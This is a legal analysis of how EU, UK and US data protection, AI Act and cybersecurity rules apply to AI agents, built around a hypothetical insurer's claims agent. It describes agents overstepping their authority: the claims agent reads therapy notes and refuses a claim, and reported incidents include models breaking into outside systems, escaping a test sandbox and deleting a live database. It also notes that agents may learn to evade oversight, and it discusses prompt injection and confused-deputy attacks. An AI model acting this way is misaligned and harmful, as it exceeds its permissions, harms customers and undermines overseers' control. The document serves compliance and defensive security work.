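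*When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), by the law professor Timo Minssen with Mark Fenwick and Paulius Jurcys, argues that agentic AI and data protection law are profoundly mismatched. Consent and purpose limitation, it argues, stop working when nobody can determine in advance what an agent will set out to do. A person cannot agree to a use that the company cannot describe. It also argues that the distinction between personal and non-personal data collapses when agents draw on so much context.

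Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", Stan reports. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, the ICO found that agents do not create a new set of data protection requirements in that field, but can change how organisations need to understand and apply the existing ones.

The regulators have the better argument on purpose limitation, because the purpose belongs to the controller, not the agent. The insurer knows that it wants to settle claims, even if it cannot predict how the agent will do so. If the agent uses data for something else, the insurer has failed to comply with the principle, but the principle is not obsolete. The distinction between personal and other data also holds up better than the mismatch view suggests. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data count as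 sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive facts from them, so more data fall under the strict rules when an agent can draw inferences.

The mismatch view is more persuasive on consent. Valid consent has to be specific and informed, but a customer who agrees to "automated claims handling" has little idea which records an agent might combine. The ICO doubts that organisations will easily obtain explicit consent for agents unless people have a genuine choice, such as a version of the service that works without their sensitive data.

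Existing law may also rule out some products that companies are already buying. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* states that agentic systems "must never take actions that break the law". No developer can guarantee that for a system with probabilistic output. The AEPD more realistically tells organisations to accept that failure is possible and plan for it. A controller must still be able to demonstrate compliance, and it will struggle to do that if it cannot say what its agent is allowed to read.

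Governments are less sure than regulators that the rules should stay the same. The UK Government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data‑intensive technologies* (2026) said that agentic AI highlights "tensions with our existing data regulation". It asked whether the definitions of controller and processor will remain suitable, and how organisations define and control the authority they delegate to agents. The Government accepted evidence until 9 September.

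In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would let a company rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. Another would confirm that operating an AI system can be a legitimate interest, which is one of the GDPR's legal bases, provided people's own interests do not outweigh it. A third would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. That exception would be little use to the claims agent, which is designed to handle health data. In February 2026 the EDPS and the EU's board of national authorities urged lawmakers to reject another of the amendments, which would narrow the definition of personal data.

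### The dental bill and the therapy notes

A customer emails the German insurer a 480-euro dental bill for a cracked tooth. The claims agent searches the customer's records and finds a therapist's notes, which the customer had submitted two years earlier to have psychotherapy approved. The therapist wrote that the customer had ground their teeth for years because of stress. The agent concludes that the damage began before the policy started and emails a refusal. The insurer had authorised the agent to approve payments of up to 500 euros, but nobody had considered whether it could refuse claims.

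The insurer is the controller and cannot blame the vendor merely because the agent chose the search. It might argue that the purpose never changed, because it collected both the notes and the bill to handle claims under the same policy. But the customer supplied the notes to get therapy approved, and the later use was sensitive, unexpected and harmful. Insurers may investigate whether a customer concealed a condition, and a human investigator with a concrete reason for suspicion might have been entitled to consult older records, but the agent had only a dental bill.

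The breach of data minimisation is easier to establish, because the insurer can check an ordinary dental bill against the policy, the dental history and the official fee schedule without reading about the customer's mental health. The agent's conclusion may also be wrong, since a remark about grinding teeth does not prove when a particular tooth cracked. If the agent stored "dental damage before policy" in its memory, the same inference could affect the customer's next claim.

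The refusal is a solely automated decision based on health data. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows insurers to automate decisions on claims, including those that use health data, if they grant the customer's request in full. It also allows automated refusals that apply binding fee rules for medical treatment, if the customer can obtain human review. An agent could therefore reject the part of a bill that exceeded the dentists' fee schedule. Section 37 does not cover a refusal based on an inference from therapy notes. The insurer would need the customer's explicit consent to that kind of automated decision, and general consent to processing health data for claims would probably not be specific enough.

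A claims handler's signature would take the refusal outside Article 22 only if the handler had really examined the case. If the handler saw a summary reading "damage predates policy" and clicked "confirm", a court could still treat the decision as automated. Even a careful review would not make the agent's earlier reading of the notes lawful.

A British insurer would have another possible basis, because UK law includes insurance among its substantial public interest conditions. The insurer could argue that an automated decision was necessary for the contract and met that condition, but it would still have to show that using the therapy notes was necessary. The minimisation problem would be the same as in Germany.

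The customer can contest the refusal, demand an explanation and ask when and why the agent opened the notes. If the agent had read the same notes and then paid the bill, section 37 would have allowed the decision. Reading the notes would still have been a breach, but the customer would have had no reason to ask about it.

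## When the EU AI Act regulates an agent

The claims agent that refused a dental bill because of a customer's therapy notes is probably not a high-risk AI system under the EU AI Act. The same agent would be high-risk if the German insurer used it to set applicants' premiums. Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and few apply to others. In its general questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission repeats an estimate from when it proposed the Act that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

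The Act entered into force in August 2024. It works like product safety law, and most of its duties fall on a system's provider rather than its deployer. Article 2 applies the Act to any company, European or not, that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act therefore covers the US company whose model runs the insurer's agent.

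### Why an agent is an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. To meet explicit or implicit objectives, it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

The claims agent meets each part of the definition. It has a level of autonomy because it approves small payments alone and passes larger ones to a person. Its objective is to settle claims. It infers what to do next from an email and a policy, and its payments and messages change things outside it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents in general meet the whole definition, and they count the notes an agent keeps in memory as adaptation.

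Inference also separates an agent from a fixed refund program, which only applies rules that people wrote. The Act's recitals exclude such programs.

A few rules apply to an agent whatever its risk class. The Act bans harmful manipulation, and the European Commission considers that ban particularly relevant to agents. The claims agent writes to customers, so the vendor must design it to tell them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The AI Omnibus (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

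### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 makes a system high-risk either because it belongs to a regulated product or because of what people use it for.

The product route covers AI that is itself a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of one. It applies only if an outside body must assess the product. The AI Omnibus narrowed this route by excluding AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The route could therefore cover an agent that controls a lift's brakes, but not one that books lift engineers' visits.

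The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. An agent working in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if its particular use is listed. Most office agents are not high-risk, because the annex does not list answering customers' questions, writing code, processing invoices or drafting advertisements. A small change in the task can make an agent high-risk. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, a finance agent that matches invoices to orders is not high-risk, but one that evaluates people's creditworthiness is.

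A provider can argue that a system used in a listed area is still not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Converting CVs into a standard format might qualify. The provider must document this assessment and register the system. The exception never applies to systems that profile people.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it does not change the system's purpose. Genuine human review can, however, take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

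### Intended purpose and general-purpose agents

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider's description therefore matters more than the agent's capabilities. This test works well for a CV-screening tool, but less well for agents, which vendors often sell as able to do almost any office task.

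The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Those uses would then count as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a provider whose advertisements show an agent ranking job applicants would not avoid the high-risk classification by banning recruitment uses in its terms of service.

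On the Commission's reading, a general office agent is high-risk until its provider clearly rules out the uses in Annex III. This is a good argument where the advertising is broad, because a company that offers an agent for "all HR work" has effectively offered it for ranking applicants. The argument is weaker where the provider simply hasn't mentioned those uses, since the Act defines intended purpose by the "specific context and conditions of use". Article 25 also implies that some general-purpose systems are not high-risk until somebody changes their purpose.

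The draft is not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. If the final version keeps the strict reading, most providers will probably exclude the listed uses in every document they publish. Any customer who ignored the exclusion would then be responsible.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

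- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Agents make it very easy to change a system's purpose. Turning an ordinary accounting program into a recruitment tool would take months of programming, but a company can give an office agent access to its job applications and type "rank these candidates". If the agent's provider had excluded recruitment, that instruction could make the company the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether a single manager changes the purpose of the whole system by asking the agent to compare two CVs. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

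The new provider then needs information that only the original provider has. Under the AI Omnibus, the original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. Article 25(4) separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the model provider, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's provider needs. Breaching either duty can now lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

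It is unclear how these rules fit together. A vendor that excluded high-risk uses does not have to help as the original provider, but it still supplies an AI system that someone is using in a high-risk system, which Article 25(4) covers. A deployer should not rely on winning the argument that Article 25(4) therefore requires the vendor to help.

### The duties that agents strain

The provider of a high-risk system must meet a set of requirements before selling it. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance and doesn't need an outside body's approval. Four of the requirements are particularly hard to meet when the system is an agent.

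**Risk management (Article 9).** The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them to an acceptable level, test the system against measures set beforehand, and repeat this throughout the system's life. A provider can no longer call prompt injection unforeseeable, but it may not know which tools a customer will connect. Giving an agent that reads a mailbox access to payments changes the risks it poses. The provider therefore has to assess combinations of tools and forbid any it has not tested.

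**Logs (Article 12).** A high-risk system must automatically record events so that people can trace how it worked and spot risks or substantial modifications. For an agent, a useful record includes each tool it called, the data it received and the permission it used, because an agent's account of its reasons is unreliable. The vendor, the model provider and the owner of an outside website may each hold part of this record.

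Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. That minimum may be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the logs of the break-in.

**Human oversight (Article 14).** The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this approach ill-suited to systems that companies buy because the systems need little human involvement. Their criticism fairly describes practice, but Article 14 does not require a person to approve every step. Oversight must match the risks and the system's level of autonomy, so a provider could require approval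 for refusals and large payments while letting the agent sort mail alone.

A stop function prevents an agent's next action but cannot recall an email it has sent or a file it has published. It also works only if someone decides to use it. In June 2026, an alert gave OpenAI's staff a reason to stop the ExploitGym run, but they saw no need to. Nannini and colleagues write that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, may learn to evade oversight.

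**Article 15** requires the provider to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Accuracy is harder to define for an agent than for a program that sorts X-rays into two groups, because an agent can reach a correct result through unacceptable steps. If the claims agent pays the right amount after reading a customer's therapy notes, a test that checks only payments will count the case as a success.

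Results from one workplace may not carry over to another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic repeated its vending-machine experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO". The shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than 1,000 dollars, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency are poor measures of an agent's performance, and that robustness, the ability to keep working despite errors and unexpected conditions, comes closest to the real concern.

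Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour, which covers prompt injection. Nobody knows how to eliminate that weakness, so the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity the Article requires cannot mean complete immunity. A provider can still limit the damage by enforcing the agent's permissions in ordinary software outside the model, as Nannini and colleagues recommend.

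### When an agent's behaviour drifts

A substantial modification is a change made after a system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, the check that the system meets those requirements. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

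This definition suits a new software version that engineers release on a known date. An agent can change in less visible ways. The model provider may update the model, a customer may connect another tool, or the agent may add notes to its memory. Suppose an agent that scores insurance applicants stores a note that patients of one clinic often leave illnesses out of their forms. Six months later, it gives that clinic's patients worse scores, although nobody has changed the software. The provider had planned for the agent to have a memory, but not for this effect.

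According to the Commission's general answers, a system's evolution in principle has no legal consequences by itself, but the provider of a high-risk system should anticipate it in its risk management. The answers do not specify how precisely the provider must predict what the agent will learn. A prediction such as "the agent may learn from past cases" would cover almost any change and make the rule meaningless. An authority could check compliance with a documented limit, such as a ban on using stored notes to change a score.

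Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift "cannot currently satisfy" the Act's essential requirements. A provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed does not know whether the system in use is still the one it assessed, so it cannot show that the system still complies.

The word "untraceable" limits the conclusion, so it does not rule out every high-risk agent. The agent's provider can fix the model version, keep memory switched off or under version control, and repeat the same tests after every change. The agent may still give different answers to the same question, but the provider can measure that variation. These controls make the product less adaptable, and the agent's provider also needs the model provider to promise not to replace the model without notice.

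### Duties on the model and the gap before release

If an agent runs on a general-purpose model, the Act places duties on the model's provider, even if the agent is not high-risk. The provider must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

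The Act classifies the most capable models as having systemic risk. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model. According to the Commission's help desk page on agents, the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Providers must evaluate these models (including by red-teaming), reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

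A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties and covers a model's autonomous abilities and use in agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains little on malicious misuse, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it. For now, the controls on a dangerous agent may therefore depend more on its model provider than on the company selling the agent.

Much less of the Act applies before release, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market or go into service. OpenAI's test of an unreleased research model seems to fit this exclusion, even though its agents broke into Hugging Face.

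The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. OpenAI meant its agents to stay in an isolated environment, so an accidental escape is hard to describe as real-world testing, even when it has real consequences.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) would not cover the other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was already on the EU market. The duties for systemic-risk models also begin earlier than the duties for systems. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen during training. In guidelines from 2025, the Commission treated the duty to manage systemic risk as covering a model's whole life. No court has decided how these duties fit with Article 2(8).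 The case for applying the exclusion is strongest for a model that a laboratory never intends to release, although hacking and data protection law still apply.

### The dates after the AI Omnibus

Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended Article 113 sets fixed dates, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again.

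| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and the duty concerning staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
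| 2 August 2027 | Duties on models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the same start dates for enforcement and for the high-risk rules. The Commission's power to fine model providers began twenty days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, so a provider could challenge a fine for that conduct.

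The postponement also covers Article 25, because that article is in the same part of the Act. A deployer that gives its agent a high-risk purpose today therefore does not yet become a provider.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The recitals treat a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early, but the exemption may be brief for an agent, because replacing its model will often count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

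### Criticism of the Act and the Commission's answer

The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient for agents, but it calls its views "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating agents' safety and security. Nannini and colleagues defend the technology-neutral definition as a deliberate choice, since lawmakers would otherwise have to rewrite it whenever developers changed their designs. They also think the Act already addresses agents' risks in principle.

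Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents fall within the definition, but argue that agents undermine three of the Act's assumptions. These are that a regulator can tell where a system begins and ends when a company deploys it, that the system's risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be divided between companies with clear roles. An agent that connects to new tools and works with other companies' agents may not fit any of these assumptions. Gardhouse and Oueslati work with The Future Society, a policy organisation that had earlier concluded that the planned technical standards would probably not fully address agents' risks, so the two criticisms are not independent.

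They also object to how the Act divides supervision. Under the AI Omnibus, the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, generally supervises an agent if the same corporate group developed both the agent and its model. National authorities supervise most other agents. If an insurer bought its agent directly from the model provider, the AI Office would supervise the seller and a national authority would supervise the insurer. A national authority that suspected the seller of a breach could ask the AI Office to act, but might wait up to four months to learn whether it would, whereas the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted three days.

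The Commission is right that the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't exclude agents. The weakness is in the high-risk class, which depends on an agent's purpose, regardless of how much it can access. Replit's coding agent could delete a live database, and Amazon's Kiro could rebuild a system that customers were using, yet Annex III lists neither writing code nor maintaining ordinary servers as a high-risk use. The Commission can add uses to the annex without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas.

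The AI Omnibus added "agentic AI" to the Act, without defining it, in a list of technologies that describes what outside assessment bodies are competent to examine. Since most Annex III systems need no outside assessment, the addition will change little for agents in offices.

### From paying dental claims to pricing health cover

The claims agent is outside the high-risk class for insurance only while it handles nothing but claims. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's draft exempts systems used "solely" for functions such as claims management.

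In January 2028 the insurer gives the agent the new task of reading applicants' health declarations and scoring each applicant from one to ten. The score determines the premium. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. PensionsEurope (2026), a pension industry body, objects to the Commission's attempt to extend this entry to personal pension products, but the entry explicitly includes health insurance. The insurer cannot call the scoring a preparatory task, because the scoring involves profiling applicants. An underwriter's signature on each premium would not change the classification either.

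If the vendor's documents limited the agent to claims, the insurer has changed the agent's intended purpose and becomes the provider. It must manage the risks, write the technical documentation, design the logs and human oversight, assess its own compliance and register the system. It may have to do this without the vendor's help. As the deployer, it must also assess the effects on applicants' fundamental rights before using the agent. It can refer to its data protection impact assessment for parts of this.

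If the vendor had instead advertised the agent for "every process in health insurance", the agent would have been high-risk under the Commission's draft when the vendor sold it, and the vendor would be its provider. A second insurer that bought the same product only to pay dental bills would have a deployer's duties for a high-risk system, which seems excessive for that use. The vendor could avoid this by selling claims handling and pricing as separate products.

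Separation would also help the first insurer. The claims agent may have stored the note "dental damage before policy" about a customer who is now applying for better cover. If the pricing agent shares that memory, a doubtful inference from an old claim can raise the new premium, and each further claim can change how the agent scores people. The insurer would have to trace those changes to show that the system still complied. A separate pricing agent with a fixed model and no access to the claims agent's memory would be much easier to defend.

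If the scoring started a few months earlier, in November 2027, the high-risk rules would not apply to the agent at first. The exemption would probably end if the vendor then replaced the model in February 2028 and the scores changed in ways nobody had planned for.

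## Security the law requires around an agent

The EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirement (Article 15) does not apply to the German health insurer's agent as long as the agent only handles claims, because that use is not classed as high-risk. The insurer must still secure the agent, because data protection law and financial regulation require it to secure every system that handles customers' records, whether or not the system uses AI. Like most security laws, these laws set a general standard and leave organisations to work out what it means for their own systems.

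### Measures appropriate to the risk

Article 32 of the GDPR, whose wording is typical, requires both controllers and processors to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure a level of security that matches the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purpose of the processing, and how likely and how severe harm to people could be. The UK GDPR has the same article.

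German law places the state of the art between the generally accepted rules of a technical field, which most practitioners already follow, and the state of science, which includes results that hardly anyone has put into practice. A safeguard can therefore be state of the art before it is common, provided that it is available and known to work. The standard also changes over time, so safeguards that were sufficient when the insurer bought its agent may no longer be sufficient two years later.

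The severity of the risk from an agent depends mainly on what it can read and do, and the likelihood depends mainly on who can supply text that it reads. An agent that books meeting rooms from an internal calendar poses little risk. The claims agent reads health records, sends email and opens messages from anyone, so it needs much stronger safeguards. The insurer has to repeat the assessment whenever it extends the agent's access.

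A successful attack does not prove that the security was inadequate. After hackers published data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that courts must examine the actual security measures and that the controller must prove they were appropriate. An insurer would find it difficult to prove this if it had never recorded why it considered its agent's permissions safe.

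Article 32 also requires organisations to ensure that any "natural person" with access to the data handles it only on the controller's instructions. This requirement covers the claims handlers but not the agent, which falls under the general security duty.

### NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act

The NIS2 Directive applies a similar standard to essential and important entities such as hospitals and power companies. Article 21 adds ten minimum measures, including incident handling, supply chain security and access control. Insurers are not on the directive's list, but their suppliers may be. If the insurer's vendor is at least medium-sized and provides cloud or managed IT services, a 2024 implementing regulation requires it to assign access rights by least privilege and to control access by systems as well as by people. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published non-binding technical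 guidance on that regulation in June 2025.

For the insurer itself, DORA is the most detailed of the EU regimes. It covers all of an insurer's information technology, although Mishcon de Reya's checklist links it to agents that financial firms use for credit or trading. Detailed rules under DORA require the insurer to uniquely identify the people and systems that access its information, grant access by least privilege, and limit shared accounts. An agent that queries a claims database is plainly a system accessing information, even though the rules do not mention AI agents. The insurer must therefore already apply two of the controls that cyber agencies now recommend for agents.

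DORA also affects the vendor. The insurer remains fully responsible for what it outsources, and its contract with the vendor must cover where the vendor processes data, how it protects that data and how it will help after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, as claims handling probably does at a health insurer, the contract must also include audit rights and an exit plan, and the insurer must consider the vendor's subcontractors, including the model provider.

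The Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer of a software product to assess the product's risks, ship it with secure default settings, protect it against unauthorised access and supply security updates. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and their remaining duties begin in December 2027. The Act covers an agent that customers install but not one that they only open in a web browser, although NIS2 may still apply to the vendor of a hosted agent as a cloud provider. If an installed app relies on the vendor's servers, the Act also covers the vendor's processing on those servers, provided the app could not perform one of its functions without it. Another company's model, reached over the internet, would probably not count as part of the vendor's product, because the vendor neither developed the model nor had it developed under its own responsibility.

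The Act's requirement that manufacturers not supply products with known exploitable vulnerabilities fits agents badly. Prompt injection is well known and nobody can eliminate it, so a literal reading would ban almost every agent that reads text from strangers. However, the Act applies the requirement on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, so an authority is more likely to examine whether the design limits what an injected instruction can achieve.

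Technical standards could settle such points, because the law presumes that a company following an official EU standard complies with the requirements that standard covers. The relevant standards were still drafts in June 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya. ENISA had found that no single international standard covered all the EU's cybersecurity requirements, and that ISO/IEC 27002, a general catalogue of security controls, covered six of the 13 requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. But its drafters did that work before researchers published the main surveys of attacks on agents.

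### The US rules

The US has no general security statute. Four regimes matter most for companies that deploy agents:

| Regime | Who must comply | Standard | Whose access the rule limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Most businesses, but not banks | No unfair or deceptive practices | Not specified |
| Safeguards Rule under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) | Financial firms under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), such as mortgage brokers | A written programme appropriate to the firm's size, activities and data | "Authorized users", defined as persons |
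| HIPAA Security Rule | Health plans, most care providers and their contractors | Reasonable and appropriate safeguards | "Persons or software programs" |
| New York's Part 500 | Banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's financial regulator | A programme based on the firm's own risk assessment | Users, according to what their jobs require |

Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a company's security practices are deceptive if it promises more protection than it provides. They are unfair if they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. A federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) that the FTC can challenge poor security as unfair.

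In 2023 the FTC alleged that Ring, a maker of home cameras, had let every employee and hundreds of contractors view customers' private videos, whether or not their work required it. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. The complaint is a useful precedent for agents, though it did not involve one, because a company makes a similar choice when it gives an agent access to every customer file to make setup easier.

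Companies get little advance warning of what Section 5 requires, so they have to infer it from complaints and settlements. Vagueness can also cause the FTC's own orders to fail in court. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to have reasonable security without specifying what that meant.

The GLBA Safeguards Rule requires firms to admit only authorised users, limit them to the customer information they need and log their activity. It defines an authorised user as an employee, contractor, agent, customer "or other person", and "agent" there has its old legal meaning of someone who acts for another. A firm would have only a weak argument that these duties do not cover its AI agent, because on the same reading the agent would have no right to enter the system at all. HIPAA avoids this problem by mentioning software, and it requires a unique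 identifier for each user.

Part 500 would bind the German insurer only if it held a New York licence. In an October 2024 letter, the state's financial regulator told firms that the regulation already required them to assess risks from AI and that the letter imposed no new requirements. Each year, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its security chief must sign a statement certifying that the firm materially complied or acknowledging that it did not, which gives them a personal reason to ask what an agent can access.

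### The UK's unfinished reform

The NIS Regulations 2018 require UK organisations that run essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the Regulations to data centres, managed IT service providers and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

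Concern about agents influenced the Bill late in its passage. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which advanced systems "act beyond their instructions", and promised to consider how the Bill could better protect essential services (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan, 2026). A week later, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and consultation would follow, so the amendment does not yet set out what a company must do.

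Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes the Bill as narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about security measures. Martin's *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026) reports that a House of Lords committee concluded in November that the Bill lacked necessary security standards and urged ministers to widen its scope. The Bill would affect agents mainly through the organisations it regulates. A vendor whose agents maintain customers' servers might count as a managed service provider, while one whose agents settle insurance claims might not.

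### What the guidance adds, and whom it binds

The statutes are general, so most of the practical detail comes from government agencies. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies published their joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it to American organisations the same day. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance in August, prompted by incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity". The NCSC's guidance is advice, although Heaton (2026) calls its contents rules in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. The NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

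In the US, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, and NIST began an initiative on agent standards the following month. Federal agencies must follow some NIST standards, but private companies have to follow them only if a contract or another law requires it. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, published non-binding guidance in December 2025 on technology risks from AI under DORA.

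None of this guidance creates a duty for the insurer, but it can affect a legal case. If several governments have recommended a cheap safeguard, a company will struggle to argue that it was not state of the art. Some US states go further, including Ohio, which gives a business a defence to certain data breach claims if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

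The joint guidance says that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the claims agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this recommendation for individuals in August, in advice about an incident. A court is unlikely to treat the recommendation as a ban, because Article 32 requires safeguards that match the risk and does not forbid risky processing. The insurer should still record why it departed from the advice and what it did to compensate.

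### Five controls

**A separate identity for each agent.** If an agent works through an employee's account, investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent or the employee opened a file, and the insurer cannot lock out the agent without also locking out the employee. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and recording it in a register. Systems should refuse any agent not in the register, and staff should regularly compare the register with the agents actually running, because some agents can start others. DORA already requires the insurer to identify the systems that access its data, but the keys and the register are only recommendations.

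**Least privilege enforced outside the model.** If a database blocks an agent from opening other customers' files, those files stay protected even when a malicious email manipulates the model. According to Heaton, the NCSC advises organisations not to rely on a model's own safety features. Filters are not reliable enough either. If a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

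The joint guidance illustrates the problem with the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to every file on a company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, although the employee's would not. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to use its own on their behalf. The remedy is to check the requester's permissions at every action. If they are checked only when the agent starts, an old approval can remain in force after circumstances have changed.

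The insurer could issue the claims agent a temporary key when a claim arrives. The key would give access to the records relevant to that claim and expire when the claim closes.

**Approval of irreversible actions.** The NCSC's interim guidance starts with how much autonomy the agent needs. An agent might only make suggestions, act once a person approves each step, or act alone. Approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo. Staff can correct a wrong database entry but not a sent email, so the insurer could let the agent update claims without approval but require a person to approve any message that sends health records to a new address.

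The joint guidance suggests that several agents could approve actions of moderate risk together, with a person also approving high-risk ones. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the same hidden text may deceive all the approving agents if they use the same model and read the same email. An approving agent should at least receive a separate description of the action, without the email that led to it.

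**Supplier checks.** An agent may choose among tools that other companies wrote. Attackers can publish a malicious tool under a name similar to a genuine tool's, and the joint guidance warns that agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. It recommends an approved list of tools and versions, which staff check regularly. The GDPR requires the insurer to choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and DORA requires it to assess its technology suppliers. Neither law specifies how to check a tool that an agent finds for itself, so the simplest answer is to stop the agent from adding tools.

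**A tested means of stopping the agent.** The NCSC advises having a kill switch. For it to work, staff have to revoke the agent's keys, cancel its pending payments and stop any agents it has started. A message telling the model to stop is not enough. Staff also have to act quickly. AISI took up to an hour after an alert to stop its test runs, and in that time an agent that settles one claim a minute would settle up to 60 more.

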